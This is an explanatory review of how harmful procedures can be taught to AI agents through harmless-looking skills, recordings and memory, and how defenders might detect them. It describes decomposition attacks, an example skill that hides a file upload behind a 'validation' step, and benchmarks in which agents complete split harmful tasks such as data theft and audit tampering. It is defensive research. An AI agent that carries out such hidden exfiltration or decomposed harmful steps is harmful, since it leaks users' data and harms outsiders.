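# Detecting harmful procedures taught to AI agents through harmless-looking steps

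## What does it mean to teach an agent a procedure, and who might abuse it?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a task, calls a tool such as a browser, email account or file system, reads the result, and then either chooses another step or ends the task. Some agents operate a computer much as a person does. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, read screenshots and used a cursor and keyboard. An agent like this can file an expense claim or book a table, but it needs to be told how a particular person or company wants the job done. People therefore teach agents procedures, which are ordered sets of steps for a kind of task. The agents carry out these procedures on real files and accounts, often with nobody watching each step.

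Whoever supplies a procedure to an agent (the instructor) gains some control over what the agent does. A malicious instructor can use that control to teach a harmful procedure whose steps each look like ordinary office work. Defenders must recognise such a procedure either when someone teaches it or when the agent carries it out.

### Four ways to teach an agent

A short request usually leaves out most of what the agent needs. *Work2Skill* (2026), a study of how to turn screen recordings into procedures, gives the example of "submit my reimbursement", which doesn't specify the internal portal to use, the receipts to attach or what to check before submission. The simplest remedy is to write down the missing steps. OpenAI's *Using skills* (2026) advises users to state the job, the required inputs, the steps in order, the output format and the final quality checks. ChatGPT will draft these instructions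 from a typed or dictated description.

People store such instructions as a skill so that they can reuse them. A skill is a folder with a plain-text file, SKILL.md, that holds a name, a description and the steps; the folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard in December. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), several dozen products have since adopted it. A skill that one person writes can therefore run in a stranger's agent. Public hubs for exchanging skills have grown quickly. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, SkillsMP, indexes over four million skill files.

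An agent reads a skill in stages. As Anthropic's *Agent Skills* explains, the agent starts with only the name and description of each installed skill, and reads the steps once a request matches the description. If the steps call for a bundled script, the agent runs it and sees the output but never the code. This keeps the model's working text short, and it also means that the agent chooses a skill by its description. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026) formally represents a skill as S = (M, W, P, T, V), where M is the descriptive metadata, W the workflow itself, P the permissions, T the list of allowed tools and V the record of origin and version. The planner, the part of the agent that chooses a skill, sees M and P but not W, where a harmful step would be.

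Older extensions restricted instructors more than skills do. Li and colleagues point out that a ChatGPT plugin could perform only the operations declared in its manifest, and that OpenAI reviewed it before publication. A skill is free-form prose that the agent treats as instructions, and the standard does not hold its author to any declaration of what the skill will access.

A third way to teach is to demonstrate the task once and let the agent work out the procedure. A fourth needs no deliberate teaching, because the agent stores lessons from its own past runs. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced in April that Codex, the company's agent app, would remember preferences and learn from previous actions. In July, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude's memory became a set of separate entries that the model reads and updates during conversations. Users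 can edit or delete these entries, but nobody has to approve one before it takes effect, so an attacker might be able to exploit memory.

### From a recording to a skill

Researchers have wanted to program computers by demonstration since the mid-1980s. Daniel Vaughan's *Record and Replay* (2026) describes early macro recorders, which replayed a session click by click and failed when a dialogue box moved a few pixels. In current products, a language model writes down the logic of the task instead. Anthropic added a first version, for browser tasks, to its Chrome extension in December 2025. OpenAI's Record & Replay followed on 18 June 2026, and Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026) reported the launch of Anthropic's Record a skill on 21 July.

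OpenAI's *Record & Replay* describes how a user can teach Codex a skill by demonstrating it on a Mac. The user chooses "Record a skill" from a menu, adds context such as the goal and the inputs that will vary, and approves the request to record. While the user does the job, Codex observes the actions and the contents of the windows. It then drafts a skill that covers when to use the workflow, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to verify the result, and the user can ask for changes. To reuse the skill, the user opens a new thread and supplies the new values, such as a different receipt or date range. Codex may then use browser actions or installed plugins as well as the mouse and keyboard, so the run may use different tools from the demonstration.

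Anthropic's tool works in Cowork, the part of its Mac app that handles office tasks. According to Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*, the tool records for up to about ten minutes, capturing the screen, clicks, typing and, if the user leaves the microphone on, speech. Narration can explain why the user skips a step or chooses one option over another. Claude reviews the recording and proposes a skill, which the user can save or dismiss. If the recording overlaps with an existing skill, Claude proposes changes to that skill instead. Anthropic does not retain the video or audio. A set of screenshots stays with the task until the user deletes the task, so anyone who later compares the skill with the demonstration has at most these screenshots to work from.

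The two tools differ in how strongly they prompt users to review a skill. Anthropic's user has to make a decision before the skill is created, although the card shows the full text only after the user expands it. OpenAI's user can go from draft to reuse without refining the skill, and the company's announcement, *Introducing Record & Replay*, calls the result an "inspectable, editable skill", which leaves inspection to the user. This hardly matters for someone who records a private expense routine, since the instructor and the user are the same person. It matters more when the skill is shared. Anthropic lets users share a recorded skill on the same terms as any other, and a colleague who installs it did not see the demonstration.

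*Work2Skill* describes in more detail how a recording turns into general instructions. Its recorder puts screen video, mouse and keyboard events and, where available, accessibility data (the labels that software exposes for screen readers) on one timeline, so that a click at certain coordinates becomes a click on a named button. A drafting agent then consults this evidence as it writes, returning to the video when it notices a gap. The researchers tell it to replace details specific to the demonstration with descriptions that fit any task of the same kind, and to keep the selection rules, calculations, dependencies between steps, stop conditions and completion checks.

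The results suggest that such skills carry over. The researchers collected 350 demonstrations and gave the resulting skills to four models. On 64 office and everyday tasks, the models scored between 4.67 and 10.54 points higher, out of 100, than without a skill. The skills still raised scores by 3.93 to 8.64 points when the researchers changed the details of each task, such as the destination, date and seat preference of a flight booking.

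In *Work2Skill*, the drafting agent never runs a skill while writing it. The final automatic check confirms that the file has the right structure and that the agent used the required tools, but *Work2Skill* acknowledges that this check does not verify that the skill is correct. The agent that later executes the skill works from the text and never sees the recording. All 350 demonstrations show legitimate benchmark tasks, so the study did not test a malicious demonstrator. Still, the method aims to preserve whatever rules the demonstrator followed, and its final check would not distinguish a harmful rule from a useful one, though the drafting model might object to a harmful one.

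A taught procedure also doesn't fix exactly what the agent will do. *UI-Mate* (2026), from a team at Tencent, divides a demonstration into subtasks, each with a goal and a criterion for completion, and treats the recorded actions as advice. When the live screen differs from the recording, the agent makes a new plan. On 33 long office tasks, one demonstration of the same task raised the rate of complete success from 17.2% to 35.4%. This flexibility makes demonstrations useful, but it also means that a reviewer who reads the procedure doesn't see every action the agent may take.

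### Teaching time and execution time

Someone could thus catch a harmful procedure at teaching time or at execution time. Teaching time runs from when the instructor supplies the procedure until someone accepts it for use. Execution time is when the agent carries it out on real data. Li and colleagues divide the life of a skill into creation, distribution, deployment and execution, and the first three belong to teaching time.

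A reviewer who checks a procedure when it is taught has time to read all of it, but does not know which files the agent will later handle. A checker that runs during execution can see the actual file and destination, but only one step at a time, so the agent may be about to take the harmful step by the time the checker sees it.

In practice the two periods overlap. Li and colleagues find that a single approval can give a skill lasting permission to act, so a hasty decision at teaching time governs every later run. Skills also change. Badhe and colleagues include a stage they call evolution, in which a new version returns for admission and inherits the trust users placed in the old one.

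### A spreadsheet skill with an extra step

Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small skill for summarising CSV files, which are spreadsheets saved as plain text. The agent reads the file, summarises it, and finally uploads the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. The skill needs no code because the harmful step is an instruction in plain English. The researchers call this the instruction channel, as opposed to the code channel, in which an attacker hides the harm in a bundled script. A scanner that examines only scripts would find nothing wrong with this skill.

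Reading the file raises no suspicion, since an agent has to open a spreadsheet to summarise it, and the user asked for the summary. Validation sounds like good practice, and in most skills it is. OpenAI recommends final checks, Codex writes a verification step into the skills it drafts, and the *Work2Skill* method deliberately keeps completion checks. A careful author would also put a validation step last. Sending data to an outside service is not odd in itself either, because people connect agents to email, cloud storage and company systems for that purpose.

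Anthropic tells reviewers to look for unexpected network calls and for operations that do not match a skill's stated purpose. This is sound advice. A reader who asks why a summary requires the whole file to leave the computer will probably catch the problem, but a hurried reader may accept "validation" as the reason. The harm also depends on facts that are not in the skill's text, such as what the spreadsheet holds, who runs the outside address, and whether the user knows about the upload and agrees to it. Uploading published rainfall figures would do no harm, but uploading a payroll would be a serious leak.

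### Who attacks whom

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) sorts risks by which party might be "misaligned": the user may ask for something harmful, the model may make a harmful mistake, or a website may be hostile. A similar division suits taught procedures, with the instructor in place of the website. The spreadsheet skill could belong to any of the three cases, and who could stop it differs in each.

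In the first case the instructor is a third party and the user is the victim. Someone publishes the skill on a hub, a user installs it for the summaries, and the publisher collects the files. Several parties can check here, and each knows something different:

- The hub can examine the skill before anyone installs it, but knows nothing about the user's data. ClawHub, one of the larger hubs, runs automatic detectors on its skills; Yang and colleagues found no scanner at SkillsMP.
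- An employer can restrict what enters the workplace. OpenAI gives workspace owners control over who may share and install skills, which is important because colleagues can, where settings allow, install a skill on someone else's behalf. Since August 2026 Anthropic has offered its Enterprise customers a scan of third-party skills at upload and after edits.
- The user can read the steps, and is often the only one who knows what the spreadsheet contains and whether the outside address belongs to anyone they deal with.
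- The company that runs the agent can watch the run itself and ask the user to confirm before data leaves.

Anthropic advises people to use only skills they wrote themselves or obtained from Anthropic, and to treat installing any other skill like installing software. Following this advice strictly would rule out most of the skills on the hubs.

In the second case, the user is the attacker and the victims are outsiders. An employee with access to customer records might teach an agent the same three steps to steal the records. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 104 tasks for this kind of misuse, including disabling firewalls, leaking confidential information and installing backdoors. A review card or confirmation prompt won't stop such a user, because the person who clicks "Save" wants the harm. The customers cannot inspect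 the procedure and may not know it exists. Prevention therefore falls to the company behind the agent, which can train the model to refuse and monitor what it does, and perhaps to the employer, which can monitor its own data.

Refusal works best when the request is openly harmful. OpenAI reported that Operator refused 97% of the harmful agent tasks in an internal test, but the prompts were overtly harmful. A request to summarise and validate a spreadsheet gives the model much less reason to refuse. Monitoring cannot easily replace refusal. Tian and colleagues found it significantly harder to spot unsafe computer actions than unsafe chatbot answers.

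Nobody intends harm in the third case. Whoever wrote the spreadsheet skill may use a real validation service and not have thought about payrolls. Yang and colleagues judge intent and harm separately. They call a skill malicious if its author means to compromise the user, suspicious if the intent is unclear, and risky if the intent is legitimate but the behaviour could do damage. These categories are hard to tell apart from the outside. Yang and colleagues rechecked 157 publicly shared skills that an earlier dataset had labelled malicious, and confirmed the label for 95.

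Agents also cause harm by mistake while following harmless requests. OpenAI tested Operator without safeguards on 100 everyday prompts and counted 13 errors, five of them severe or hard to undo, such as sending an email to the wrong recipient. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) collects 300 tasks in which the user's instruction is benign but the outcome can still be harmful. Some involve a scam page or hostile pop-up, while others cover harms the agent itself causes, including data leaks and damage to the system.

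This third case is easier in one respect, because everyone involved is honest and would act on a warning. The author would correct the skill, and the user would decline the upload. Confirmation prompts, which are useless against a malicious user, work well here. OpenAI estimated that they cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. But the case is harder to detect, because there are no signs of malice to find. Badhe and colleagues note that an agent can even breach confidentiality by chaining skills that are harmless separately, with no attacker involved. In that situation, no single author has written anything that needs correcting.

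## How can harmless steps add up to a harmful procedure?

When an agent leaks data by chaining skills that are harmless separately, the harm lies in the combination. An attacker can also arrange such a combination on purpose. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define this deliberate version, which researchers call a decomposition attack. Let h be a harmful goal, such as stealing a company's customer records. The attacker splits h into a sequence of k requests, q1 to qk, that meets two conditions:

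- q1 ∪ q2 ∪ … ∪ qk ⊨ h
- qi ⊭ h, for every i from 1 to k

Read ⊨ as "is enough to achieve". Together the requests achieve the harmful goal, and no single request achieves it.

Pramod and colleagues consider a user who sends requests to an agent one after another. Their definition also fits a taught procedure if the q's stand for its steps, although the instructor may deliver all the steps together in one file. The two conditions don't include motive, so they also cover a procedure that does harm by accident.

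The definition requires only that no step achieves h, so a step can still do some other harm. In one of Pramod and colleagues' sample trajectories, the agent sends a phishing email, collects the passwords that come back, logs in and mails the stolen data to the attacker. Sending the phishing email does not deliver the data, so the sequence qualifies, but anyone who checked that step alone would have good reason to stop it. The procedures that are difficult to detect meet the stricter condition that no step achieves any harm on the checker's list.

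Not every step has to contribute to the harm. The harmful sequences in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark contain three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. In principle, two requests in a sequence of seven could cause all the harm while the other five are ordinary work. In the spreadsheet skill described earlier, only the reading and upload steps are needed for the leak.

### "Harmless" depends on what the checker can see

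Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by its view (the part of the trajectory it reads), its cadence (the points at which it gives a verdict) and its scoring function. If two trajectories look identical within the view, no scoring function can distinguish them, even if one ends in a finished report and the other in a theft.

In the spreadsheet skill, a checker that reads only the upload step cannot tell which file is being uploaded. Reading the earlier steps as well may identify the file, but not who runs the outside address.

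A verdict of "harmless" therefore means that a particular checker found nothing on its list in what it could see. The list itself also has gaps. Pramod and colleagues point out that any written safety specification is incomplete because nobody can know all harmful intents in advance.

A step can therefore pass because the checker lacks either the other steps or facts about the world. These problems have different remedies, and most of the theory is about the missing steps.

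### Two skills that pass and a pair that fails

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, give a small example. They describe each skill by its capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network or starting other programs. A policy then forbids any object O that can both read files (FR) and send data out (NO):

flag O if {FR, NO} ⊆ Cap(O)

Suppose skill A reads expense files and skill B is a productivity tool that sends data to an online service. The policy gives these results:

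| Object | Reads files | Sends data out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A | yes | no | pass |
| Skill B | no | yes | pass |
| A and B installed together | yes | yes | fail |

Every row applies the same rule, first to one skill and then to the set of skills that the agent can use. A hub that scans each upload separately would correctly apply its policy and approve both A and B.

The spreadsheet skill would fail this test by itself because it both reads and uploads the file. A scanner that checked each step separately would make the same mistake with that skill as the hub makes with A and B.

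The example assumes that the agent runs all its skills in one session with nothing separating them, so it can pass what A reads to B. Wang and colleagues call this a common worst case and acknowledge that many products are stricter. A sandbox around each skill, a list of approved network addresses or a confirmation prompt could each interrupt the sequence.

The policy is also crude. An agent that emails a report to a client has to read a file and send data, so having both capabilities doesn't mean it will leak anything. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a flagged pair as a candidate for review. Their scanner flagged about 22% of the pairs it examined, and they estimate that fewer than one in five of the matches behind those flags are real risks. They use "safe" to mean only that a skill matches none of ten forbidden combinations.

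### The general result

Spera (2026) turns this kind of example into a theorem in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. The framework has a set of capabilities and a set of rules, and under each rule an agent that has all of certain capabilities can also obtain certain others. The closure of a starting set of capabilities A, written cl(A), contains A and everything the agent can obtain by applying the rules repeatedly until they add nothing new. An agent is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

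The theorem states that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The proof needs three capabilities, u1, u2 and f, where f is forbidden, and a single rule that u1 and u2 together give f. Then:

- cl({u1}) = {u1}, which is safe
- cl({u2}) = {u2}, which is safe
- cl({u1, u2}) = {u1, u2, f}, which is unsafe

In the skill example, u1 is reading files, u2 is sending data and f is the ability to leak a file.

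Two safe agents can make an unsafe pair only because the rule joins its conditions with "and". If each rule had only one condition, anything the pair could reach would trace back, through a chain of rules, to one starting capability, and whichever agent held that capability could have reached the same result alone.

Rules with several conditions are common in ordinary work. Spera examined 900 recorded tool-using runs from two public benchmarks and found at least one such rule in 42.6% of them. The figure is approximate because an automated method identified many of these rules and annotators checked only a tenth of the runs by hand. It also includes harmless dependencies. In Spera's example, a travel agent needs the traveller's profile, a flight search and a hotel search before it can work out the best price.

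Spera concedes that the phenomenon is old. Logicians knew of it in the 1970s, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine privileges. The theorem shows only that the failure is possible and, as Wang and colleagues note, does not predict how often it occurs among real skills. It does rule out certifying each skill once and then treating any collection of certified skills as certified.

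A defender who can examine the whole collection can pool its capabilities and needs to compute only one closure. With n capabilities, m rules and at most k conditions per rule, the work grows in proportion to n + mk, which is quick even for a large collection. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) connects the same framework to Datalog, an established language for applying rules to databases.

The defender needs a complete list of rules for this check, because if one is missing, the closure may wrongly appear safe. The framework also assumes that an agent never loses a capability it has gained. A one-time permission would break that assumption, though it would tend to cause false alarms rather than missed harms.

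The hardest requirement may be knowing what each skill can do. Wang and colleagues inferred capabilities by matching patterns in the skills' text and code. When they had a language model label 50 of the same skills, the two sets of labels agreed only slightly (a score of 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### The same problem on phones

Android had this problem years before agents did, because it grants permissions to each app separately. *COVERT* (Bagheri, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2015) presents a tool that builds a formal model of each app from its installation file and then checks a group of apps together. The paper describes how one app could copy the phone's identifying number to a folder on the memory card, and another could read that folder and send its contents over the internet. Together the two apps leak the number, though neither alone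 takes it from the phone to the network.

The leak illustrates how COVERT could be extended. Most of the testing dealt with a different weakness, in which an app that lacks a permission gets another app to use that permission for it. For example, an app that isn't allowed to make phone calls might get a carelessly written one to dial a premium-rate number.

One experiment closely resembles the skill example. Bagheri and colleagues took existing safety rules for single apps, such as a ban on holding permission both to receive and to write text messages, and rewrote them to cover combinations of apps. On a collection of Android malware, the single-app rules detected 30 problems, and the rewritten rules detected 52, including all of the original 30. For one rule, the count rose from 2 to 11.

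Checking combinations also produced false alarms. The researchers reviewed 30 warnings about a group of 50 open-source apps by hand and confirmed 18. In one false alarm, COVERT correctly found that a relaxation app sent out a kind of message that a texting app would accept. But the message lacked the fields that the texting app needed to send a text.

Agents are harder to analyse this way. COVERT looks for a specific route, such as a message that one app sends and another accepts. Two skills can combine without such a route in their files, because the agent itself can carry text from one to the other. Wang and colleagues add that Android deterministically follows declared permissions, while an agent's behaviour varies with the prompt and the underlying language model. A defender can still work out which combinations are possible, but can say much less about which ones the agent will act on.

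### Leaks that no single run reveals

Rules about capabilities don't cover another way safety can be lost. In the 1980s, security researchers studied computers shared by people with different clearances. They wanted a property called non-interference, which means roughly that nothing a user with high clearance does affects what a user with low clearance can observe. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) gives the classic result on joining such systems. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, two systems that each have non-interference can lose it when someone connects them.

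Whether a property survives when systems are joined depends partly on how they are connected. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found that properties of this family generally survive if the systems run side by side or if one feeds the other, but generally do not survive feedback, where outputs return as inputs. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference survives joining without feedback, and gave a way to preserve it when joining systems with feedback.

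Designers can avoid losing a security property when they combine parts by choosing, at the start, one that carries over to the whole system. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes such a property, called restrictiveness, which a combined system has if all its parts have it. Designers can then certify each part separately before combining them.

These theorems can't be applied directly to agents, even though agents run on feedback, with the result of each tool call returning to the model and influencing the next call. The theorems assume an exact account of everything each system might do, with every input and output marked as secret or public, and a skill written in prose doesn't provide one. McCullough's result is best taken as a warning that a combination of skills may leak secrets even if each skill alone does not, since it proves nothing about any particular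 pair of skills.

McLean shows that these properties belong to the full set of runs a system could produce, not to any single run. This is one limit on what a defender can enforce by watching a run, even if they see every step. If a system repeats each secret input as a public output one moment later, any single run could also have come from a harmless system whose public outputs happened to match. The leak becomes visible only when someone compares runs and finds that the public output changes with the secret. A reviewer who reads the procedure in advance has an advantage, because the instructions apply to all runs and the reviewer can ask what would change if the secret were different.

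### Why filtering by meaning falls short

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) apply this question to language models in *LLM Censorship*. They consider a filter that lets permitted text through and replaces everything else. Many such filters are semantic. They judge a text by its meaning, usually with the help of another language model.

Their argument starts from the fact that a forbidden text w consists of pieces and a structure S that fits the pieces together:

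w = S({e1, e2, …, en})

Each piece e may be permissible. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its individual functions can be benign. If a user requests the pieces in separate conversations, the filter evaluates each one without the others and without S. A more intelligent filter would not help, because the existing one already classifies each piece correctly. Banning the pieces would not work either, because a user can keep dividing them until only letters remain, and a model that cannot output letters is useless. The researchers credit Isaac Asimov with a similar idea. In his fiction, several robots each perform a seemingly innocent act and together poison a person.

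Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the user must know S, know which harmless requests will produce the pieces, and be able to collect them in separate contexts. Sometimes these requirements are so demanding that the attack achieves nothing. For example, a person who can arrange single letters into a forbidden text must already have the text. The argument shows that a filter of this kind can't guarantee safety, but how much the attack helps someone varies from case to case.

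An attacker is in a weaker position when teaching an agent a procedure. For the agent to assemble the steps, the instructor has to supply the structure or rely on the agent to work it out, and when all the steps are in one file, a reviewer can read them together. Glukhov and colleagues did not analyse filters that combine several sources of information, such as a user's inputs and the model's outputs, though they expect the attack to work against these too. That seems right if the pieces still arrive in unconnected conversations. It is much less convincing when a reviewer has the complete procedure, because the argument depends on the filter lacking the other pieces.

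A chatbot user can combine harmless answers into a harmful procedure out of the provider's sight. Glukhov and colleagues observe that when a model instead sends instructions to a tool such as an email service, the tool itself may combine permitted outputs into forbidden behaviour. The harm is then more immediate, but it takes place in a system that somebody can inspect.

They have another argument that does apply to a defender with the full text. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or all lack it. This holds even if the algorithm can read the entire program, so no general method can always determine whether a script in a skill is malicious.

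Rice's theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real ones, but they cite malware detection as evidence that the problem stays hard in practice. Even in theory, the theorem only rules out a checker that is right about every program. A cautious checker could reject anything it fails to understand, though it would also reject some harmless scripts. Undecidability is hardly the main obstacle to checking three plain-English steps about a spreadsheet.

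### When the defender has every step

Even when a reviewer has the whole procedure, the closure has to start from everything the agent can use in a session, including other skills, plugins and the tools built into the product. If the agent can already send data without a new skill, then installing one that only reads files completes the forbidden pair. A reviewer who checks only that skill would pass it, but one who includes the agent's own tools might have to flag every skill that reads a file.

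Better accounting of what a procedure can do will not settle every case. A payroll clerk might teach an agent to open the monthly salary file and upload it to the company's pension provider. A thief could teach the same steps with a different address. Both procedures read a file and send it out, so a rule based only on capabilities must flag both or neither. To tell them apart, the reviewer has to find out who owns the address and whether the employer agreed to send the data there.

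## Do agents carry out harmful tasks when these are split into harmless-looking requests?

Experiments suggest that even well-trained agents usually fail to recognize and refuse a harmful task when it is split into harmless-looking requests. Some agents refuse about nine in ten harmful tasks when the tasks are stated outright, but the same agents refuse far fewer when the tasks arrive in pieces, and they often complete them. In most of these experiments, a user sends one request at a time, which differs in important ways from an instructor writing a whole procedure in a file.

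### Early experiments on chatbots

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, considered an attacker who can use both a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that often complies. The attacker gives the strong model the difficult but harmless part of a job and the weak model the easy, harmful part. In one test, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of 300 cases, while neither got much above 3% alone. Llama 2 succeeded in only 3.3% of cases when it did both parts, so splitting the job hardly helped without the second model. Weak models that could already do some of the work gained less. Mistral 7B, for example, went from 24% alone to 50% with Claude's help. Claude wrote only secure code in these combinations, so a developer who tested it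 alone would have found nothing wrong.

An attacker may also want knowledge, and piece it together from answers that are each acceptable. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much a small attacking model learned about dangerous topics in biology and chemistry by putting harmless-looking questions to a larger, filtered model. They tested it with multiple-choice questions, which let them compare the probability it gave to the correct answer before the exchange (p) and afterwards (p′):

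leakage = p′ × log(p′ / p)

The logarithm grows with the improvement, and the factor p′ lowers the score when the attacker still knows little afterwards. With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores about 2, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, which is also ninefold, scores only about 0.02.

On the biology questions, splitting leaked about twice as much information as PAIR, an established automated attack (0.95 against 0.43 with one attacking model, and 0.59 against 0.28 with another). It also set off the safety filter less often. The advantage was smaller in chemistry, and with one attacking model it could have been due to chance. Glukhov and colleagues also proved that any defence that guarantees a limit on such leakage makes the model less useful to honest users, because they need some of the same facts as attackers.

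PAIR is a jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker works towards the forbidden output over a conversation, often adapting each message to the last reply. The attacker still needs that output, which the model may never produce in a decomposition attack. *Helpful to a Fault* tests agents with multi-turn attacks, using STING, an automated tester that pursues an illicit plan step by step and follows up on the agent's replies. Agents completed substantially more illicit tasks this way than from a single prompt.

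Newer chatbots still answer most of the harmless-looking questions that a harmful task is split into. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split each of 600 harmful goals into five questions and asked eight models these questions in separate conversations. The models answered 89.7% of the questions without any refusal, partly refused 7.2% and refused 3.2% outright. GPT-5.2 gave the most partial refusals (19.2%), but its answers still contained fragments that helped with the harmful goal. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, a panel of language models often judged that the larger models' combined answers gave an attacker more practical help.

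Liao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for this. Training moves a model towards the answers its training data supports. Let R* be the probability that k answers drawn from that ideal source combine into something forbidden, and R the same probability for the real model's answers. Then:

|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

Here Δ is the average distance between the model's answers and the ideal ones. With five questions and Δ = 0.01, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.16. Larger models tend to have a smaller Δ, so their risk must lie closer to R*. The bound does not imply that risk always rises with size, because if the training data lacks the ingredients for a particular harm, R* is low and a better model's risk will stay near it.

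### DecompBench

Agents can change things as well as answer questions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested them on tasks that use working databases, code repositories, chat and file storage. Its benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks in eight categories. Audit tampering and financial crime make up almost half, and the rest include data theft, sabotage and harassment.

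The researchers designed the tasks to be divisible. They wrote 101 outlines by hand, as graphs showing which steps depend on others, and filled them in with specific actions from a catalogue of 335. Each task had to be harmful as a whole, require several dependent steps, and be too hard for a weak model that had no safety training. A language model then split each task into three to nine subtasks (six on average), each meant to look harmless on its own.

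Every agent received each task both whole, as a single request that stated the harmful goal, and split into subtasks given one at a time. The researchers cleared the conversation history after each subtask, as if the requests came from different accounts, so only the agent's changes to files and databases carried over. A task counted as completed if the outcome passed every check, and as refused if the agent declined even one subtask. About three quarters of the checks followed fixed rules, and a language model judged the rest.

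| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

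Six of the seven agents refused 88.3–96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5–16.6% of the split ones, even though they had about six chances to refuse each split task. The success rate of attacks on these six rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, refused far fewer of the whole tasks. Every agent refused less often in all eight categories when the tasks were split.

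Agents complete more harmful tasks when the tasks are split, partly because they refuse less often and partly because splitting turns one hard job into several easier ones. GPT-5-mini completed none of the unsplit tasks, even though it accepted about 12% of them.

To check that the subtasks looked harmless, the researchers ran all 1,522 through three guard models, which are classifiers trained to flag unsafe text. The models classified each subtask without the rest of its task and labelled about 97% harmless. A person who read 150 subtasks agreed with the models' labels between 95% and 99% of the time. So the agents were mostly not overlooking openly harmful requests. The check is weaker evidence of what a colleague would think, since someone who knows the company might find a request odd even if a stranger would not.

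Another control tested whether an attacker needs a capable agent. The researchers gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusal training removed. It never refused, but it also failed to complete any task and passed only 5.9% of the individual checks. An attacker therefore can't just give these tasks to a weak model that never refuses, and has a reason to split them up for a stronger one. But the control didn't test the weak model on the separate pieces. It might have managed some of them, and the attacker wouldn't need the stronger agent for those.

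### Why some split tasks still failed

The six agents with high refusal rates still failed to complete 32–57% of the split tasks. Refusals accounted for only 12–32% of those failures, and for Qwen3-Coder-30B the share was under 3%. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the rest to a lack of capability. Agents sent malformed commands, misread a value left by an earlier subtask, or ran out of steps. In 57% of GPT-5-mini's failed runs, the first error came in the last third of the sequence. By then the agent may already have made some of the harmful changes, so a failed attack can still do damage.

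Defenders shouldn't rely on these mistakes, because better agents will probably make fewer of them. In the benchmark, however, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The two larger models refused more often, but the researchers attributed their failures to overthinking after reviewing the trajectories. That explanation is uncertain, because the benchmark counts every unfinished task without an explicit refusal as a capability failure, even if the agent stalled because it had become wary.

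### When the agent can see earlier requests

*Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that kept their conversation history, which gives them their best chance of noticing a pattern. Its benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, takes 365 harmful tasks, mostly from earlier benchmarks, and spreads each over an average of about three turns. Spreading the tasks out raised the attack success rate by an average of 16 percentage points across six models. The increase ranged from 8.8 points for DeepSeek-v3.2 to 27.1 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Only about 30% of the sequences divide the task into parts, while the others leave it intact and disguise it. Attacks on Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded at similar rates for both kinds, 69% for divided tasks and 73% for disguised ones.

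Access to the earlier requests may therefore help an agent, but it isn't enough to protect it. Kothamasu and colleagues ran three agents on both benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused about 20% of the split tasks in MT-AgentRisk, compared with 6% in DecompBench. Kothamasu and colleagues suggest that DecompBench's subtasks reveal less of the harmful goal. The lack of earlier requests in DecompBench may also contribute, and the comparison doesn't separate these explanations. The original tasks differ too. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 32% of MT-AgentRisk's tasks when it received them whole, compared with 0% of DecompBench's, so splitting had less room to increase its success rate on MT-AgentRisk. With splitting, the rate rose to 45% on MT-AgentRisk and 68% on DecompBench.

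Li and colleagues also propose a defence called ToolShield. Before using a new tool, the agent reads the tool's documentation, works out how the tool could do harm alone or together with the agent's existing tools, tries these cases in a sandbox and writes down what it learned. These lessons stay in the agent's context. On MT-AgentRisk, ToolShield cut the attack success rate by 30 percentage points on average, and the rate for Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 72% to 22%. LlamaFirewall, a set of external filters, reduced the rate by only 3% on a sample of 100 tasks.

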